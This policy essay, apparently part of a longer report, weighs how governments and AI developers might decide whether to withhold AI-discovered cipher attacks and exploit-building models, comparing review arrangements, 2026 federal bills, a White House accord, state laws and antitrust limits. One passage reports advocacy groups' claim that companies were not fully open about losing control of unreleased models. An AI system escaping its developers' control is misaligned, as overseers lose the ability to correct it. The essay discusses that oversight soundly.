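Wallerstein's first condition for voluntary review was a small field, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. AI research is far larger. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a single statement in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Outsiders can make discoveries too, as Luo did with a commercial model.

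There are also too many results now for the old procedure to handle. The NSA handled about 46 papers in the first two years of voluntary review. At that rate, it would need about 13 years to read the 300 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October.

Officials could review AI models instead of papers, because only a few companies build the most capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It suggests that the government might test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

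Wallerstein's next condition was an agency that understood the subject. The NSA still meets it for code-breaking, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the government's other testing. The same commentary warns that a requirement to pass a test before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. Wallerstein counted the NSA's own use of cryptography as an advantage. It makes the NSA a better judge of a finding, but also gives it a reason to want some flaws left unfixed.

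His last condition was that few papers caused trouble, and the NSA objected to 2 of the 46 papers. Dangerous results may still be rare in code-breaking, since the published attacks on HAWK, reduced AES and lattices threatened no system in use. But they are common in the search for software flaws, where reviewers judged most of the findings they checked from Anthropic's scans to be serious.

The conditions therefore fit code-breaking research at a few American companies fairly well, but they fit general hacking ability poorly. Even for code-breaking, officials could not easily copy the whole 1981 bargain, which gave authors reasons for any request to withhold their work, a committee to appeal to and the freedom to publish anyway. No government would willingly leave a company free to publish a working attack on the encryption that banks use.

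### When publication helps defenders

Many AI researchers had borrowed a lesson from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps because the software's maker can then repair it. After the argument over GPT-2, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that this lesson might not hold for AI research.

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. Its value to defenders depends on how much effort people put into finding a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it reaches everyone who needs it. A software company can fix a flaw by sending a patch to millions of computers, but there is no equivalent way to stop people from believing a convincing fake.

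By this reasoning, Anthropic was right to publish its attack on HAWK, since Luo independently found a weaker attack and the designers could change the scheme before anyone relied on it. It is harder to decide what to publish about encryption already in use, because a replacement exists but takes years to install. In this case defenders need less information than attackers, which favours publishing a warning and withholding the method. The NSA and the companies did this on 2 December, though they could probably have named the algorithms as well.

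Glasswing shows how important it is to get repairs to users. Maintainers repaired flaws so slowly that publishing the unrepaired ones in May would have helped attackers more than defenders.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argued for judging an open model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. It also found that existing research was not good enough to measure this. The marginal risk test supports Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April, when no public model came close to its record of building exploits. It counts against the June order, at least for the abilities in Amazon's report. Marginal risk also changes over time. By December anyone could download a Chinese model about as capable as Mythos 5, so a decision to withhold should come with a date for reconsidering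 it.

Goldwasser's argument for attacking ciphers in the open implies that researchers may gradually lose the shared record they use to judge which schemes deserve trust, even if they have a good reason to withhold each attack. Judging each case separately can miss this loss.

### Six arrangements compared

The table applies the three tests to the main ways of deciding what to withhold. The United States has not yet tried a statutory licence for AI models, so that row describes what such a law could achieve.

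| Who decides | Legitimacy test | Leakage test | Defender test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, as with Mythos Preview | Lawful and explained, but people refused access had no outside appeal | Closed rivals caught up in weeks and open-weight models in about seven months | Good for chosen partners, weaker for volunteer maintainers |
| Developers jointly | Doubtful if rivals agree to limit competition | Binds only those who join | Good if they also warn users together |
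| An agency, by informal request | Fair in the 1980s, when authors could refuse; poor in 2026, with no published reasons or appeal | Does not reach foreign laboratories | Depends on whether the agency warns users; a pause produces no new warnings |
| An agency, by export order | Poor in June: doubtful authority, no reasons and little court review | Other models could already do the work in Amazon's report | Poor: security teams lost access too |
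| An agency, under a statutory licence with court review | Potentially the best, if the law sets a clear standard and a deadline | No better against foreign or open-weight models | Depends on how quickly officials decide |
| An independent panel | Good if members can see the secrets and publish their reasons, but needs a law to bind anyone | Each person with access is another possible source of a leak | Could give defenders more weight than an intelligence agency would |

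None of the six proposals can stop a capable laboratory abroad, so they differ mostly in how they treat the people they restrict and the people who need protection.

An independent panel has the shortest record. The appeals committee of 1981 could only advise, and the National Research Council's committee studied policy without ruling on individual cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies today either run outside evaluations themselves or choose the firm that does. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Secrecy is a difficulty, but most members of the National Research Council's committee saw classified evidence, and the committee still published its whole report.

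### The proposals and laws of late 2026

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three main bills on frontier models, but none had become law. Each bill would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and three states had passed their own laws.

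| Proposal or law | Who decides | On what standard | How to challenge it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, using private verifiers | No binding federal safety standards | Federal court | Developer reports by the time of release |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department, using private verifiers | Approval after an outside evaluation | Federal court | Before release |
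| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary, using government evaluators | Safety standards set by the government | Federal court | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| White House Accord | Each company | Its own internal controls, which an auditor checks | No formal route | Auditors in place by 31 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | Its own published safety framework | Court, if the state seeks a fine | Incident reports within 15 days |
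| New York's RAISE Act | Each developer | Its own published safety framework | Court, if the state seeks a fine | Incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Each developer | Its own framework, with an outside audit | Court, if the state seeks a fine | Annual audits from 2028 |

Under the three federal bills, a developer could challenge a refusal in court in the usual way, under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress provided otherwise. Most of that law's protections did not apply in June because the export statute excludes them.

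### The three federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July version would have required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, restrictions and risks, with redactions for reasons such as national security. Large developers would also have had to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day. Government-licensed private verifiers would have checked the largest developers' work.

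Trahan's revised bill does not set binding safety standards, and it is hard to see how officials could fairly block a model without them. Anthropic made the same complaint in June. The bill's supporters could reply that nobody yet knows what the right standard is, and that reports and outside checks would supply the evidence for one. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it does little to justify letting officials suspend a model before they have said what the grounds for suspension are.

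Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues compared to putting the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had made the mistake of leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. The approval requirement could delay tools that defenders need, and an administration could use it to favour its friends. But officials were already delaying models without published rules, so a statute could make the process fairer if it set a deadline and required a stated reason for every refusal.

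The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. A rule about releases would not have covered the models Anthropic and OpenAI used to find cryptographic weaknesses, because those models were unreleased. The draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities, and would hold developers liable when a model harms a third party through an action nobody intended.

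Hashim and colleagues thought the draft's biggest problem was time. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. That 18-month delay is at least two and a half times as long as AISI's estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models. The emergency power would begin much sooner. Jacobs described it as a targeted authority for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors promised due process, but for the first 18 months officials could stop a model without most of the tests and standards meant to guide that decision.

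Anthropic had circulated a bill, which *Politico* published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Any law that requires officials to give reasons and answer to a judge will make blocking a model harder than it was for Lutnick in June. The fair question is whether Anthropic's draft added obstacles beyond those, and the company's commercial interest is a reason to look closely.

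### Voluntary commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check whether they worked, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about 10 people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The SI Force, a White House body, later set a December deadline for hiring auditors.

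Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, had urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards. They wrote that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The accord's advantage is speed, since it produced a deadline within about three months, while no federal bill had passed. Its signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law. Even so, an auditor who checks a company's controls does not decide whether the company should withhold a model.

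The June executive order's voluntary framework does deal with release, but it has drawn a different criticism. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026), a legal commentator objected that the order neither defines the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model nor limits how long that stage can last, so a model could stay with the government and a few favoured firms indefinitely. Large companies might welcome this, because it would protect their position. Smaller laboratories were unhappy that officials kept the finished framework private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The administration's best reply is that a developer may decline to take part, but that is less reassuring after the June order.

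### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar. It covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

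These laws leave the decision to withhold a model with the developer, but make it easier for outsiders to see whether it kept its word. They may also fit encryption poorly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California and New York define a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or property damage that a single incident could cause. A broken cipher might lead to thousands of separate thefts, none large enough to count.

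Companies often object that following different state rules is costly, and the first federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many of those rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress removed its sweeping override. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. By December, none of the three bills would have overridden stronger state laws. States can learn from one another while Congress debates. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argued that California's choices in carrying out its law would affect AI policy well beyond the state.

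### Antitrust law and joint decisions

Rival developers that agree to withhold or delay their products could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. A federal court will decide whether there was an agreement and whether it harmed competition. Either side can appeal, and such cases often take years.

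The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements. Rivals may hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. A private agreement to delay models would be much riskier. An official's informal encouragement might not protect the companies, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that tacit government approval did not excuse companies for fixing prices. If AI companies agreed among themselves to pause research because the NSA had asked each of them to, they could not safely rely on that request as a defence.

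Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies agree to delay products or keep out competitors and justify this as a safety measure. Guidance has worked for a narrower purpose. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. By the same reasoning, one AI developer should be able to warn another about a weak cipher, but an agreement to keep a model off the market would not be covered. Guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers, so protecting companies from their lawsuits would require a statute.
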